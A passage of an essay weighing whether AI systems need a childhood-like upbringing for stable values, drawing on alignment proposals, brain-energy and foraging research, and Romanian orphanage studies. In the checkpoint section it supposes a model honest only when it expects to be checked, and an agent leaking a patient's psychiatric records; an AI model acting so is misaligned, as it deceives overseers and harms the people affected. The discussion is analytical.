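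The island experiment is also less favourable to premise 4 than Derek thinks. The digients in it were copies of digients whose owners had brought them up and paid for their reading lessons, yet their habits disappeared once nobody reinforced them. Derek could reply that their childhood was unfinished, and he does call them abandoned children. But then a supporter of the necessity view has to say how anyone can tell when a childhood is finished. Derek himself doubts that digients will ever reach maturity, since the idea of a point where development levels off comes from biology.

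Andro, a digient from a line whose designers favoured asocial and obsessive personalities, shows the firmest loyalty in the book. His owner trains him as a personal assistant, and he then refuses to work for anybody else. A company that wants to use him makes its executives look and sound like his owner, but this fools him for a couple of hours at most. His attachment is extremely stable, but it is to a person, and the company wants him to care about doing the job well, whoever is asking. It has to go back to earlier saved copies of him and try to train them differently.

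### What each author means by "essential"

None of these writers quite claims that stable values strictly require a childhood. Derek, a character in Chiang's story, comes closest, but he is talking about whether minds develop at all, and the same story includes digients who learn mathematics from software with little human company. Stinson also writes mainly about intelligence. She reports the view that truly intelligent systems would need to "emulate" the way children learn from toys and caregivers, and emulation would allow a substitute for childhood.

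*Bounded Alignment* makes the substitute claim most firmly. It says that robust alignment "must become part of their character" and takes human development as the model for achieving this. Aydin and colleagues make the same claim less firmly. They call their approach a critical need, but they concede that it may well not solve the problem alone and could serve as an extra layer of safety on top of present methods, which is closer to saying that a childhood would help than that stable values need one.

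Mossakowski and Grass call their proposal a "bet on developmental robustness", which is a weaker version of the substitute claim. They also lean towards the ownership claim, because they want an AI to form its own norms and eventually become a subject, a being with its own point of view and moral standing. However, they do not say that only a childhood could make those norms its own.

Gopnik does not commit to any of the four claims. She writes that attention to caregiving "might also be one key" to alignment, which is compatible with the substitute claim and even with the humans-only claim, since engineers can learn from a process without needing to repeat it. Christian compares AI training with caregiving mainly to find out what care is, and makes none of the four claims.

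### The only worked example

The unstated fifth premise, that only a childhood can produce stable values, rests almost entirely on the human case. Practically everyone we know to have lasting values had a childhood of some kind, but when every known case shares a feature, the cases cannot show whether that feature is necessary. For thousands of years every lamp burned something, yet artificial light turned out not to require a flame.

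The best reply is that humans are still the only known example of how stable values develop. Developers who do not know which part of growing up makes values last have good reason to keep as much of it as they can, especially if a mistake could do great harm. This argument supports caution even if childhood is not strictly necessary.

Any AI upbringing will leave out most of what happens to a child, such as hunger, illness, siblings and fear of the dark, and the proposals differ in what they keep. Aydin and colleagues keep the stories and their order but have no caregiver who responds to the learner. Mossakowski and Grass keep a partner who responds, but their parenting starts after pretraining. *Bounded Alignment* adds inborn drives and a more animal-like design. Humans grow up with all of these, so the human example cannot show which of them an AI would need. Developers would have to know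 what each part of a childhood is for to choose between the proposals.

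## The argument that childhood compensates for biological limits

Children have several handicaps as learners. Their brains are unfinished, their bodies are easy to injure, they have seen very little of the world, and they can gain experience only in real time. Adults make up for this by feeding, guarding and teaching them, and by waiting for them to mature. According to the constraint view, an upbringing contributes nothing more than this to lasting values, so developers can skip it for a machine learner, which lacks these handicaps.

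Suppose a father holds his five-year-old daughter's hand at the kerb. She misjudges the speed of cars, has crossed perhaps a few hundred roads, and could be killed by one mistake. If she had an adult's judgement, the memory of a million crossings and several lives, she would not need him to hold her hand. But holding her hand may also teach her that somebody cares whether she gets hurt. The constraint view therefore requires both that machines lack a child's limits and that childhood does nothing else on which stable values depend.

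### Feeding the brain before the body

The best evidence that slow growth has a biological cause comes from measurements of the brain's energy use. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined existing PET scans of the brain's glucose uptake with MRI scans of its volume, then compared the brain's consumption with how fast children gain weight. At birth, the brain uses glucose at a rate equal to 52.5% of the body's resting metabolism in boys and 59.8% in girls. In childhood, this rises to about two thirds of resting metabolism, which is more than 40% of all the energy a child needs in a day.

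Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) reports that the brain's share of the body's energy peaks at about age four, when weight gain is slowest. As that share falls, growth speeds up in proportion until puberty. Kuzawa and his colleagues conclude that the body has to grow slowly to leave enough energy for the brain.

A breeding experiment with guppies also suggests that growing a large brain slows the body's growth, which two curves moving in opposite directions cannot prove on their own. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* reports that when all the fish had a fixed supply of food, young females from lines bred for large brains grew more slowly than those from small-brained lines. Another possible explanation in the paper is that a large brain may simply take longer to develop. *A model for brain life history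 evolution* reaches a similar result by calculation. Its model animal has to divide its energy between brain and body, and the best division produces slow growth in childhood and a later spurt, much as in humans.

AI training uses a great deal of electricity, but a network has no body whose growth must be delayed to free up that energy. If children grow slowly because their brains need the energy, developers have no such reason to make a machine develop slowly.

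However, the energy budget does not explain all of childhood. The brain's energy demands ease after about age five, yet children need another decade or more to become adults. The energy budget also does not explain why a young brain needs so much energy. Kuzawa's answer is that "we have so much to learn", and he points out that the number of connections in the brain peaks at the same age as its energy use.

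### Helpless babies and clever parents

Newborns may be helpless because of the shape of the human body. Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose that helpless babies and intelligent parents drove each other's evolution. A baby with a large head has to be born early to fit through the birth canal, and then needs more skilful care, so more intelligent parents raise more surviving children. Intelligent parents also tend to have large brains, which their children inherit, so the next generation has to be born earlier still.

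Piantadosi and Kidd's mathematical model multiplies a baby's chance of surviving birth by its chance of surviving childhood. The first falls as head size at birth increases past a fixed value. The second is e^(−γM/I), where M is the time the child takes to mature, I is its parents' intelligence and γ sets how dangerous life is. With γ at 0.4, the value they mainly use, a child that takes 12 months to mature has a 55% chance of surviving childhood if its parents score 8 on the model's intelligence scale, but 30% if they score 4. In simulations, populations that already had fairly large brains and early births moved towards larger brains and earlier births. Populations with late births tended to go the other way.

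Piantadosi and Kidd tested the central assumption on 23 genera of non-human primates, using weaning age as a measure of how helpless the young are. Genera that wean later scored higher on intelligence, and adding brain size to weaning age barely improved the prediction. They still call their theory tentative, and their simulations are sensitive to the settings. Biologists also disagree about how early human babies are born. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* contrasts an older claim that babies are born a year too early compared with other apes with a newer estimate of seven months, based on brain size.

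AI systems do not have to fit through a birth canal, so this reason for a helpless start does not apply to them. But Piantadosi and Kidd also think people may have become good at reading one another's intentions because they had to look after helpless children. If so, care helped shape the minds of the whole species over many generations. Whether each child needs care to develop good values is a separate question, which the primate data do not test.

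Babies are also mature in some respects. *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* notes that a newborn's brain has only 26 to 30% of its adult mass, against 40% in chimpanzees, but already combines information from different senses in a mature way. Babies' movement lags far behind their perception, so they spend months watching people they cannot move away from. The paper treats this dependency as the basis of human social learning.

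If infant helplessness began as a by-product of difficult births and later acquired a use, it would be an exaptation. It still would not follow that a machine needs to be helpless. A language model in pretraining also takes in what people say and do and cannot avoid that exposure, and this requires no physical weakness.

### Learning to forage

Perhaps childhood is long because people have so much to learn. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) developed this idea into embodied capital theory. Humans rely on foods that are nutritious but hard to get, such as game and buried tubers. Young people spend years acquiring the strength, knowledge and skill to get these foods, while their parents feed them. As adults, they make up for this by producing far more food than they eat.

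Hunting fits the theory fairly well. Work by the anthropologist Kim Hill and his colleagues found that hunters bring in the most food almost 20 years after their strength peaks, according to Arizona State University's *Measuring a lifespan of learning* (2020). *The life history of human foraging* (Koster, McElreath and colleagues, 2020) later analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. On average, hunters were most productive between 30 and 35, and they stayed highly skilled through much of adulthood.

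Only 7% of these records came from people under 20, so they are better evidence about adults than about children. They also complicate the theory. *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis With Help From Older Dependent Children* points out that skill rose faster with age than the original theory predicted, and that the Tsimane, who farm and forage in Bolivia, had acquired most of their skills by 20. If hunters continue to improve into their thirties, people evidently don't have to be children to learn to hunt.

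A better test looks at children who missed some of the practice. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) discusses such a test among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania. Anthropologists paid Hadza volunteers to dig for tubers and shoot arrows at targets. Children who had spent years away at boarding school did no worse than children who had lived in the bush all their lives. Men and women also dug equally well, although they had had very different amounts of practice.

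Research on the island of Mer, between Australia and New Guinea, fits the theory even less well. Children there took longer to match adults at gathering shellfish than at spearfishing, whereas the theory predicts the reverse because spearfishing is harder to learn. Gathering shellfish probably took longer because it demands more size and strength, so the need to grow seems to have held children back more than the need to learn.

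Pretelli and her colleagues tried to reconcile such findings by pooling data on 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. On average, children brought in about a fifth as much food at age five as they would at 20, and about half as much at ten. They came close to adult levels early for fruit, but improved slowly for tubers and game. Embodied capital theory predicts this pattern. But the measure of skill covered strength as well as knowledge, so the researchers conclude only that children get better through "an unknown combination of learning and growing".

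*Ontogeny of Foraging Competence in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus capucinus)* found that adults did better than younger monkeys with fruits that were hard to get at, but not with easy ones. Adult males and females did about equally well with the hard fruits, which suggests that strength was not the main reason for the adults' advantage. So some animals need time to learn to feed themselves, even if that need does not explain the full length of human childhood.

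The constraint view holds up whether children are mostly growing or mostly learning, because a machine does not need to grow and may be able to learn the same things faster. It is also compatible with a third explanation that Pretelli and her colleagues mention, that humans have long childhoods simply because they have long lives.

However, all these studies measured foraging. A child may learn to find fruit by eight and at 16 still be learning when loyalty to a friend becomes a betrayal of someone else. Nobody has plotted honesty by age in a curve like the one for gathering tubers, so we cannot tell from the foraging evidence whether children need a long childhood to acquire values.

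### Freedom to explore

Gopnik explains childhood as a solution to a problem that many learners face, and disagrees that a child is mainly an adult with parts missing. The problem is when to explore and when to use what they already know. For example, people have to try new dishes to find better ones, but if they do so every time, they eat many bad dinners. Gopnik argues that a protected childhood lets people explore widely first, while adults protect them from the consequences of their mistakes, and focus on getting results later.

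The psychologist David Bjorklund similarly argues that some forms of immaturity are useful in themselves. A four-year-old who thinks she draws brilliantly will keep drawing, whereas an accurate opinion of her work might make her stop. Other researchers have suggested that young children's limited memory helps them learn language. Immaturity also has disadvantages. *Reflections on the Role of Differentiation Processes in Forming Behavioral Phenotypes* cites Bjorklund on how long human babies need to be carried and looked after, but reports that most authors think the benefits of slow development outweigh the disadvantages.

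Gopnik's explanation challenges the constraint view, because the choice between exploring and exploiting is not a biological limit. A program that learns to play chess by trial and error faces it too. If it settles on the first opening that wins a few games, it may never find a stronger one. A machine might therefore need a protected period of exploration as much as a child does.

A machine can have a protected period for exploration without a family. Developers can let a program lose a million practice games of chess and can directly set how often it tries something new. Such training is common in machine learning and would serve the same function as one part of childhood.

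It is less clear that exploration helps make values stable. A learner that searches widely among possible values may find better ones or worse ones, such as cruelty, and it has to stop searching at some point if its values are to last. Gopnik's theory gives a reason for an open period before a settled one, but it doesn't explain what would make the learner settle on kindness.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

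A child who drinks bleach may die, so parents lock the cupboard. AI developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. If a run goes wrong, they can use a checkpoint to restore the network exactly as it was before the mistake and continue from there.

Checkpoints also let researchers give several models the same early training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on different mixtures of text to see how the mixture affected their behaviour. For one model, they reused a checkpoint from earlier work instead of starting again. A full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 AI chips, equivalent to running 100 of them for roughly eight days. Repeating a lost run would have been expensive but possible, whereas a parent cannot repeat a child's first years.

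The constraint view is therefore right that a machine learner doesn't need protection from its own fatal mistakes. Its developers can even deliberately allow these mistakes. For example, they might put a model in charge of a simulated nuclear power station, let it cause a meltdown, and train it on what went wrong.

Restoring an AI from a checkpoint, however, does not undo the harm it has done to other people. Suppose an AI agent with access to a hospital's computers sends a patient's psychiatric records to her employer. The developers can restore the agent to its state that morning, but they cannot make the employer forget what he read. A checkpoint protects only the learner, while a child's slow growth also protects other people. Copying makes this worse, because thousands of copies of an agent can make the same mistake at once, whereas children mostly make their mistakes one at a time.

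A checkpoint is also useful only if somebody notices the fault. Developers can see a wrong answer in arithmetic at once, but a model that has learned to be honest only when it expects someone to check may seem fine through months of training. By the time developers discover the problem through a serious lie, they may have no saved copy from before the problem began, or no way to tell which copy that is.

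Developers can deal with some of this by handing over control gradually, as Mossakowski and Grass propose. That would restore some of the protection that other people get from a child's slow growth.

### Four thousand childhoods of text

Language models are usually trained on far more language than children hear. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to train them on about as much as a child receives. The organisers start from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. That adds up to 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which they round up to 100 million.

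Tice and her colleagues trained each of their main models on about 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. If a token averages three quarters of an English word, a common rule of thumb, that is about 412 billion words.

| Learner | Words | Number of 100-million-word childhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by age 12 | up to about 100 million | 1 |
| A model trained by Tice and colleagues | about 412 billion | about 4,100 |
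| Olmo 3, in pretraining | about 4.4 trillion | about 44,000 |

A child who heard 7 million words a year would need about 59,000 years to hear as many words as the smaller of these two models was trained on. The result does not depend much on the rule of thumb for converting tokens to words, since even at half a word per token the training text would amount to 2,750 childhoods' worth of words.

Children learn far more from each word than machines do. They also see, touch and do things, which a word count leaves out. But machines can learn from less text than they usually get. The best entries in the 2023 BabyLM contest trained on no more than 100 million words, yet they scored higher on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Developers can therefore overcome a shortage of words by collecting more text or by designing a better learner.

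It is less clear whether more text can replace correction. A novel may show how a lie destroys a marriage, but it can't respond to its reader. When a boy tells his sister that the biscuit tin is empty, and it isn't, his mother can respond to that particular lie and to his excuse that he never said *completely* empty. No amount of reading gives a learner this information, because it depends on what the learner has just done.

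Reinforcement learning provides some correction, but the supply of judgement limits it. People can read only a tiny fraction of what a model writes, and they may disagree about whether an answer was honest or merely careful. Developers can make correction plentiful by having another AI system judge the answers, as Anthropic has done. The quality of the correction then depends on the judging system's values, which someone has to check.

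Being cared for differs from both reading and being corrected. Text can teach a learner a great deal about what care is, but a man who swindles lonely widows may understand loneliness better than most people do and still not mind causing it. A model that has read 4,000 childhoods' worth of text should have little need of an upbringing if children behave badly mainly because they don't know better. But if children also have to come to care about other people, more information may not accomplish the main task of an upbringing.

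Defenders of the constraint view can reasonably reply that a model trained to predict text learns to write like a kind person and like a swindler, and that later training can favour the kind person. If the model then reliably acts like someone who cares, it may not matter that nobody ever cared for it. Developers can also choose much of its training text. Tice and her colleagues added documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations to one model's training. These made up only about 1% of the total, but by the same rule of thumb they came to roughly 4 billion words, as many as a person hears in 40 childhoods. The amount of text does not show whether such training produces lasting values, so that has to be tested by experiment.

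### Twenty years in a week

A machine may also be able to get through its experience much faster than a child. In Byrnes's rough calculation for a brain-like AI, a computer chip can switch every half a nanosecond, while most operations in a neuron are accurate to perhaps five milliseconds, so the chip is about 10 million times faster. Brains make up for slow parts by running a great many of them in parallel. If engineers are 10,000 times worse at this than the brain is, the machine would still run 1,000 times faster than a person and get through 20 years of experience in 7.3 days.

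Byrnes stresses that the real figure could be much lower or higher. His argument depends only on the machine being much faster than the people who raise it. Suppose its developers want it to spend 5,000 hours talking with a human caregiver, which is only about 40 minutes a day over a 20-year childhood. People cannot talk 1,000 times faster, so this would take 208 days even if the conversations went on day and night. The rest of the upbringing would take a week. If the caregiver paused for ten seconds to think, the machine could have almost three hours of experience before she answered.

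Developers would probably need several attempts to get the training right. Ten attempts would take about ten weeks without human contact and almost six years with it. Byrnes worries that careful teams would lose the race to teams that had persuaded themselves, rightly or wrongly, that human contact was unnecessary. The time saved also gives developers a reason to want the constraint view to be true, so other people have good reason to ask them for evidence.

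Byrnes suggests some ways to save time. Ten copies of the AI could each talk to a different person for an hour, and the developers could then merge what the copies had learned. He thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much as ten hours of conversation in a row, especially if the topics differed. The AI could also watch videos of people at high speed. Byrnes does not know whether this would work but considers it worth exploring, because he believes people learn social behaviour more by watching others than by interacting with them. He doubts developers could leave out interaction entirely.

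These shortcuts would spread information efficiently, but they are poorly suited to forming attachments. A child who has ten babysitters for an hour each does not get what she would from ten hours with her grandmother, who remembers at four o'clock what the child promised at two. Merging might give the AI ten sets of memories, but it would not give any of the ten people a history with it. If a lasting bond helps make values stable, the slow part of the upbringing may be what developers most need to keep; otherwise, they can speed up almost everything.

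### The limits that come back

Some of the limits in this argument do not apply to machines. An AI has no growing body that competes with a brain for energy, its size is not limited by a birth canal, and it does not have to be kept alive through infancy. Its developers can also give it more language than any child will ever hear. The constraint view is persuasive on these points, and it gives the best available explanation of why children grow slowly.

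The other limits still apply to an AI because it has to live among people. Its mistakes can permanently harm them even if the AI itself is unharmed. People have little time to judge its conduct, however much text it has read, and they cannot converse any faster. Faster chips don't change these limits. A better-designed AI might need less human help, but its developers would first have to show that it had acquired good values without that help.

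The constraint view is weakest on attachment. Babies may well have evolved to form bonds because a baby that clings to its mother is less likely to starve or wander off. But the same bond could also later make the child care about its mother's good opinion. The studies of brain energy, weaning and foraging don't rule this out, because none of them examined what children came to value.

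## What severe early deprivation shows about attachment and values

If attachment makes values stable, children who spend their first years with nobody to attach to should grow up caring about other people less, or less reliably. No researcher could deliberately raise children that way, but Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu kept abandoned children in institutions where a few staff looked after many infants. The practice continued after he fell from power in 1989. Two research projects followed some of these children into adolescence or adulthood after they moved to families. Their results are the strongest human evidence for the necessity view.

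### A trial of foster care

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is still the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. Lucy King and Kathryn Humphreys explained on AJP Audio (2023), the podcast of the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, that families adopting from an orphanage may choose children who were already doing better, so comparing adopted children with those who stayed in the orphanage would mislead.

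*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (King et al., 2023) describes the trial and combines almost 20 years of its results. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The remaining 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old, and their parents had abandoned them at or soon after birth. The researchers drew the children's identifiers from a hat to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution.

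Bucharest had hardly any foster care at the time, so the researchers set up their own network of 56 families. Social workers supported the foster parents and encouraged them to commit emotionally to the child as well as meet practical needs. The children moved in at an average age of just under 23 months. Researchers assessed both groups at 30, 42 and 54 months, and again at 8, 12 and 16 to 18 years. The trial itself ended at the 54-month assessment, when the Romanian government took over the foster families.

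The two groups became more alike over time. The researchers kept no child in an institution for the study, and Romania was moving children out of institutions anyway. By the age of 18, all but 13 of the usual-care children had gone to live with a family, and 37 of the 65 foster children the researchers followed up had left their original foster family. King and colleagues still compare the children by their original random assignment, because sorting them by where they ended up would bring back the problem of families choosing the healthier ones. The trial therefore compares an early move to a well-supported family with a later move, or occasionally none. A whole childhood without caregivers would presumably do more harm than this comparison shows.

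### What foster care changed

King and colleagues express the differences between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The largest difference they found, 0.61, means the average foster child had milder symptoms than roughly 73% of the usual-care group.

| Outcome, averaged over all ages | Foster care compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of reactive attachment disorder | 0.61 lower |
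| IQ | 0.39 higher |
| Symptoms of disinhibited social engagement disorder | 0.35 lower |
| Physical size | 0.28 higher |
| Anxiety and low mood | 0.22 lower |
| Aggression and defiance | 0.15 lower, not statistically significant |
| Symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | 0.05 lower, not statistically significant |

A child with reactive attachment disorder rarely turns to an adult for comfort, while a child with disinhibited social engagement disorder may happily walk off with a stranger. Foster care reduced both disorders, and King and colleagues found little sign that its benefits faded between infancy and adolescence.

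But these are effects on attachment itself. A toddler who gains a foster mother is more likely to run to her when he falls over. We can't yet infer from this whether he will grow up honest or kind. Aggression and defiance are closer to values, and foster care made almost no difference to them in early childhood and clearly helped only in adolescence.

Adolescents who had stayed with their original foster family also had fewer symptoms than those who had moved on, by 0.25 standard deviations. This fits the idea that a lasting bond matters, but difficult children may also be more likely to lose a placement. The researchers found no difference between the two groups at the start of the trial, which makes this second explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

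Much of the evidence comes from caregivers' reports, and King and colleagues acknowledge that foster parents may describe a child more kindly than institution staff would. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a review that maps the research, rated six reports from the project as raising some concerns about bias. The effects on IQ and physical size are harder to attribute to caregivers' bias, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the child.

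### Guilt and empathy at twelve

Psychologists use the term "callous-unemotional traits" for a lack of guilt and empathy combined with shallow feeling. These traits are the closest measure these projects had of whether a child cares about other people.

*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) compared 95 children from the Bucharest trial, assessed at an average age of 12 years and 9 months, with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. The children who had started life in institutions had higher levels of callous-unemotional traits on average. Among boys, those randomly assigned to foster care had lower levels than those assigned to usual care.

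This is the best single piece of evidence for the premise that attachment gives a child a reason to adopt other people's standards. The families and the boys did not choose each other, yet an average of almost eleven years after placement, the two study groups differed in something close to values.

Humphreys and colleagues claim this benefit only for boys, however. Dividing 95 children by sex and type of care leaves about two dozen in each group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect in girls or produced a chance difference among boys. If the effect is confined to boys, proponents of the necessity view need to explain why, since girls also have to learn to care about people.

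In the study, caregivers' responsiveness to distress statistically helped explain why foster care benefited boys, but their warmth did not. If one foster mother cuddles a boy all day but tells him to stop fussing when he grazes his knee, and another is brisker but always comes when her boy cries, the result suggests that the second boy would be less likely to become callous.

That conclusion is weaker than the main result because the study randomly assigned boys to foster care, but not to responsive foster mothers. A boy who cries openly is easier to respond to than one who goes silent. He is also less unemotional to start with, so he might have scored lower at twelve whoever had looked after him. *Don't want to raise a psychopath?*, Tulane University's news item about the study, advises in its headline being sensitive to a child's distress. That may be good advice, but the trial compared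 foster families with institutions and did not test whether ordinary parents can prevent callousness by being a little more attentive.

*Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review of studies of foster and institutional care, also found higher average levels of callous and unemotional traits in these children than in the general population. But the studies had not measured the traits before the children entered care, so they don't establish the cause. The review suggests that foster children and their carers influence each other, because a callous child can exhaust their carers.

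### Romanian adoptees in Britain

The English and Romanian Adoptees study follows children whom British families adopted soon after Ceaușescu fell. *Child-to-adult neurodevelopmental and mental health trajectories after early life deprivation* (Sonuga-Barke, Kennedy and colleagues, 2017) follows them to ages 22 to 25. The study began with 165 children from Romania, most of them from institutions, and 52 adopted within Britain who had not suffered deprivation. The Romanian children were between two weeks and 43 months old when they arrived. How long each child had spent in an institution depended largely on when the regime collapsed, and much less on the child's own characteristics, although the children were not randomly assigned.

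The length of deprivation mattered a great deal, but risk did not rise steadily with it. Children who had spent less than six months in an institution did about as well as the British adoptees on most measures, in both childhood and adulthood. Risk rose steeply among those who had spent between six and twelve months there. Children who had spent more than six months had higher rates of symptoms resembling autism, poor attention with overactivity, and excessive friendliness towards strangers. These problems lasted into adulthood, despite up to two decades in stable and supportive families. About 36% of this group were unemployed as young adults, compared with 14% of the British adoptees.

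Other results were more encouraging. Many of the children with longer deprivation had a low IQ at six, but by adulthood low IQ was no more common among them than in the other groups. Of the 72 whom the researchers could still assess as adults, 15 had shown none of the measured problems at any age. In the same group, 68% described a good relationship with their adoptive parents, compared with 50% of the British adoptees, though that difference could be due to chance. By their own account, then, most had formed a bond later despite a long period without care.

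These adoptees provide little evidence for or against the strict claim that no learner can reach stable values without a childhood. Even the child who arrived at 43 months had more than fourteen years of family life before adulthood, so those who turned out well still had a childhood, though it began badly.

### Callous but well behaved

The British study also measured callous-unemotional traits. *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) examined whether these traits go together with conduct disorder, a pattern of serious and repeated misbehaviour. The researchers sent a 24-item questionnaire to the adoptees and their parents shortly after the assessment at age 15, and counted roughly the top fifth of scorers as high.

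Most of the high scorers had no conduct disorder. This was true of 19 of 22 according to their parents, and 24 of 25 according to the teenagers' own answers.

The high scorers also did not differ significantly from the others in how long they had lived in an institution, although the result was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08). The study does not confirm the Bucharest finding, but it is poor evidence against it because the sample was small, and a cut-off that always labels about a fifth of the sample "high" cannot show whether the adoptees were more callous than other teenagers.

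A teenager can apparently feel little for other people and still behave acceptably. Kumsta and colleagues suggest that the adoptive families may have kept this lack of feeling from showing in the teenagers' behaviour, and thought it worth checking again once the adoptees were living independently. If they are right, some of these teenagers behaved well because their families were still supporting them.

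The adult follow-up offers slight evidence of this. Its measure of conduct problems covered dishonesty, fighting and defiance. When the children were six, parents reported no more of these problems in those with longer deprivation than in the British adoptees, but by the early twenties they reported clearly more. King and colleagues likewise found an effect on aggression and defiance only in adolescence. Young children may behave well mainly because adults are watching them, in which case a difference in what they care about would show only once adults supervise them less.

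It would be an attractive result for the necessity view if it held up, but the adoptees' own reports spoil it.

 

In their early twenties, they rated their own conduct no worse than the British adoptees rated theirs. Each project also used different questionnaires at different ages, so an effect that appears late may partly reflect a change of questions.

### Keeping a rule alone

Almost all children have somebody to attach to, so studies of ordinary families compare how secure those attachments are. They test whether children who can count more on a caregiver to help also treat others better. Costa Martins, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents*, describe a link between secure attachment and helping, sharing or comforting as a key assumption of attachment theory. Of the 703 articles they found, only 16 met their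 criteria. They excluded studies of intervention programmes, which are best able to separate cause from correlation.

There is more evidence on empathy. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents*, pooled 212 results from 50 studies with 24,572 participants. They point out that researchers think attachment and empathy may strengthen each other. For example, a toddler who notices that his father is sad and pats his arm is easy to be close to. Parents and children also share genes, which could make both warm.

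The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska studied whether children keep rules when nobody is watching, which is closer to the question of values. In her studies, children who had a warm and responsive relationship with a parent were more likely to do so. *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules* also uses one of her tools, a questionnaire that asks mothers whether their child avoids forbidden behaviour when no adult is present, owns up without prompting, and wants to make amends. The questionnaire's obvious weakness is that it relies on a mother to report what her child does in her absence.

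Leaving the child alone with a temptation avoids that problem. In *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, an experimenter told children aged four and a half that they could win a prize by guessing which stuffed animals lay under some scarves, without peeking or touching with more than one fingertip. The experimenter then left for three minutes. The game was impossible to win without cheating, and coders recorded every three seconds whether the child was keeping the rules. Afterwards the experimenter apologised for using the wrong animals and let the child play an easier round until they won.

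The study's main conclusion is that similar parental control leads to different outcomes in different children, depending on how each child sees the parent. "Don't touch that" may sound like help from one father and like bullying from another. This supports a more specific version of premise 1, that a good relationship changes how a child interprets a rule. But a three-minute test at age four is too short to show whether the value is stable. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same children through new friends, temptations and years of later learning.

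### From comfort to conscience

These studies suggest two ways attachment could produce values. One is through cooperation. A girl whose mother usually responds to what she wants becomes willing to do what her mother wants. Because she tidies up willingly and not out of fear, she comes to think of herself as someone who tidies up, and she keeps tidying when her mother leaves the room. This would explain how a wish to please a parent could become the child's own standard.

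The other way starts from distress, and it fits the result for the Bucharest boys better. After a few thousand times of crying and having somebody come, a child has learned that crying means something is wrong and that people do something about it. He already understands this when another child cries at nursery. A baby whose cries bring nobody may stop crying, and he has little reason to think that anyone else's tears call for a response.

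Both accounts offer a plausible link between the kind of care children received at one age and their scores at another, but neither follows directly from the data. The second also relies heavily on a statistical analysis of one fairly small group of boys.

### Food, toys and talk

Institutions deprived children of much more than attachment. *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure* reports that children in the institutions the British adoptees came from were often malnourished, had hardly any toys and spent their time in cots with minimal social contact. Adoption changed all of these conditions at once. Foster care in Bucharest was designed mainly to improve children's relationships, but it also changed the other conditions to some extent, since it raised IQ and physical growth as well as reducing attachment disorders.

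Callousness could therefore have come from something other than a missing bond. In the British study, the teenagers with high callous-unemotional scores had an average IQ of about 89, compared with 98 for the rest. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* proposes, from the Bucharest data, that deprivation impairs the ability to learn which things go together, and that this leads to depression and social problems. A boy who is slow to connect his teasing with his sister's tears may keep teasing her without being any less attached to her.

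Some evidence does point to care rather than food as the cause. Sonuga-Barke and colleagues note that similar developmental problems are common among children from less depriving institutions that looked after them well. But those problems are again inattention, overactivity and difficulty dealing with people, which are not values, since a very inattentive person can be scrupulously honest.

Recent work has the same limitation. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* extends the Bucharest results to irritability, and *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* examines what the young people understand about turning to others for support. In the British cohort, *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* looks at emotional symptoms and deprivation-related problems, and Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues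 (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, follow those problems over time. These are sensible priorities for helping the adoptees, but they leave the study of values with little beyond callous-unemotional traits, which each project's main paper on the subject measured at a single age. A single measurement can show how much guilt a twelve-year-old feels, but not whether that guilt will last.

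### Damage and missed lessons

Even if the evidence were much better and showed beyond doubt that people who miss early care end up with weaker values, it would not follow that an AI needs care. The substitute claim and the humans-only claim both allow that deprivation harms children, so the answer for AI depends on how deprivation causes that harm.

Practically every baby who survived in the human past had caregivers, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that develops well without them. Going without care may injure such a brain, or it may leave the brain sound but deprive the child of a lesson, such as that other people's distress matters. The difference is important for AI because a language model has no infant brain to injure, but it could well have missed the lesson.

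The adoptees' lasting problems look more like injury than missed learning. Their families had up to twenty years to teach them how to behave with strangers, and many still had difficulty as adults. Their IQ scores look more like missed learning that they later made up. It is harder to tell which explains callousness. The Bucharest finding about responsiveness to distress suggests missed learning, because it links callousness to one particular experience. But a caregiver who answers a baby's cries also calms the baby, and months of unrelieved stress might injure a young brain directly.

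Moving a child from an orphanage to a family both ends the deprivation and gives the child examples of people responding to distress. Developers could separate the two in a machine by training it on many such examples without first putting it through anything like an orphanage.

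## How much ordinary upbringing shapes adult values

Most children grow up in families rather than orphanages, and families differ a great deal in how strict, devout, affectionate or quarrelsome they are. If attachment and staging make values last, we might expect these differences to show in the adults the children become. For many traits, twin and adoption studies find that they have very little effect.

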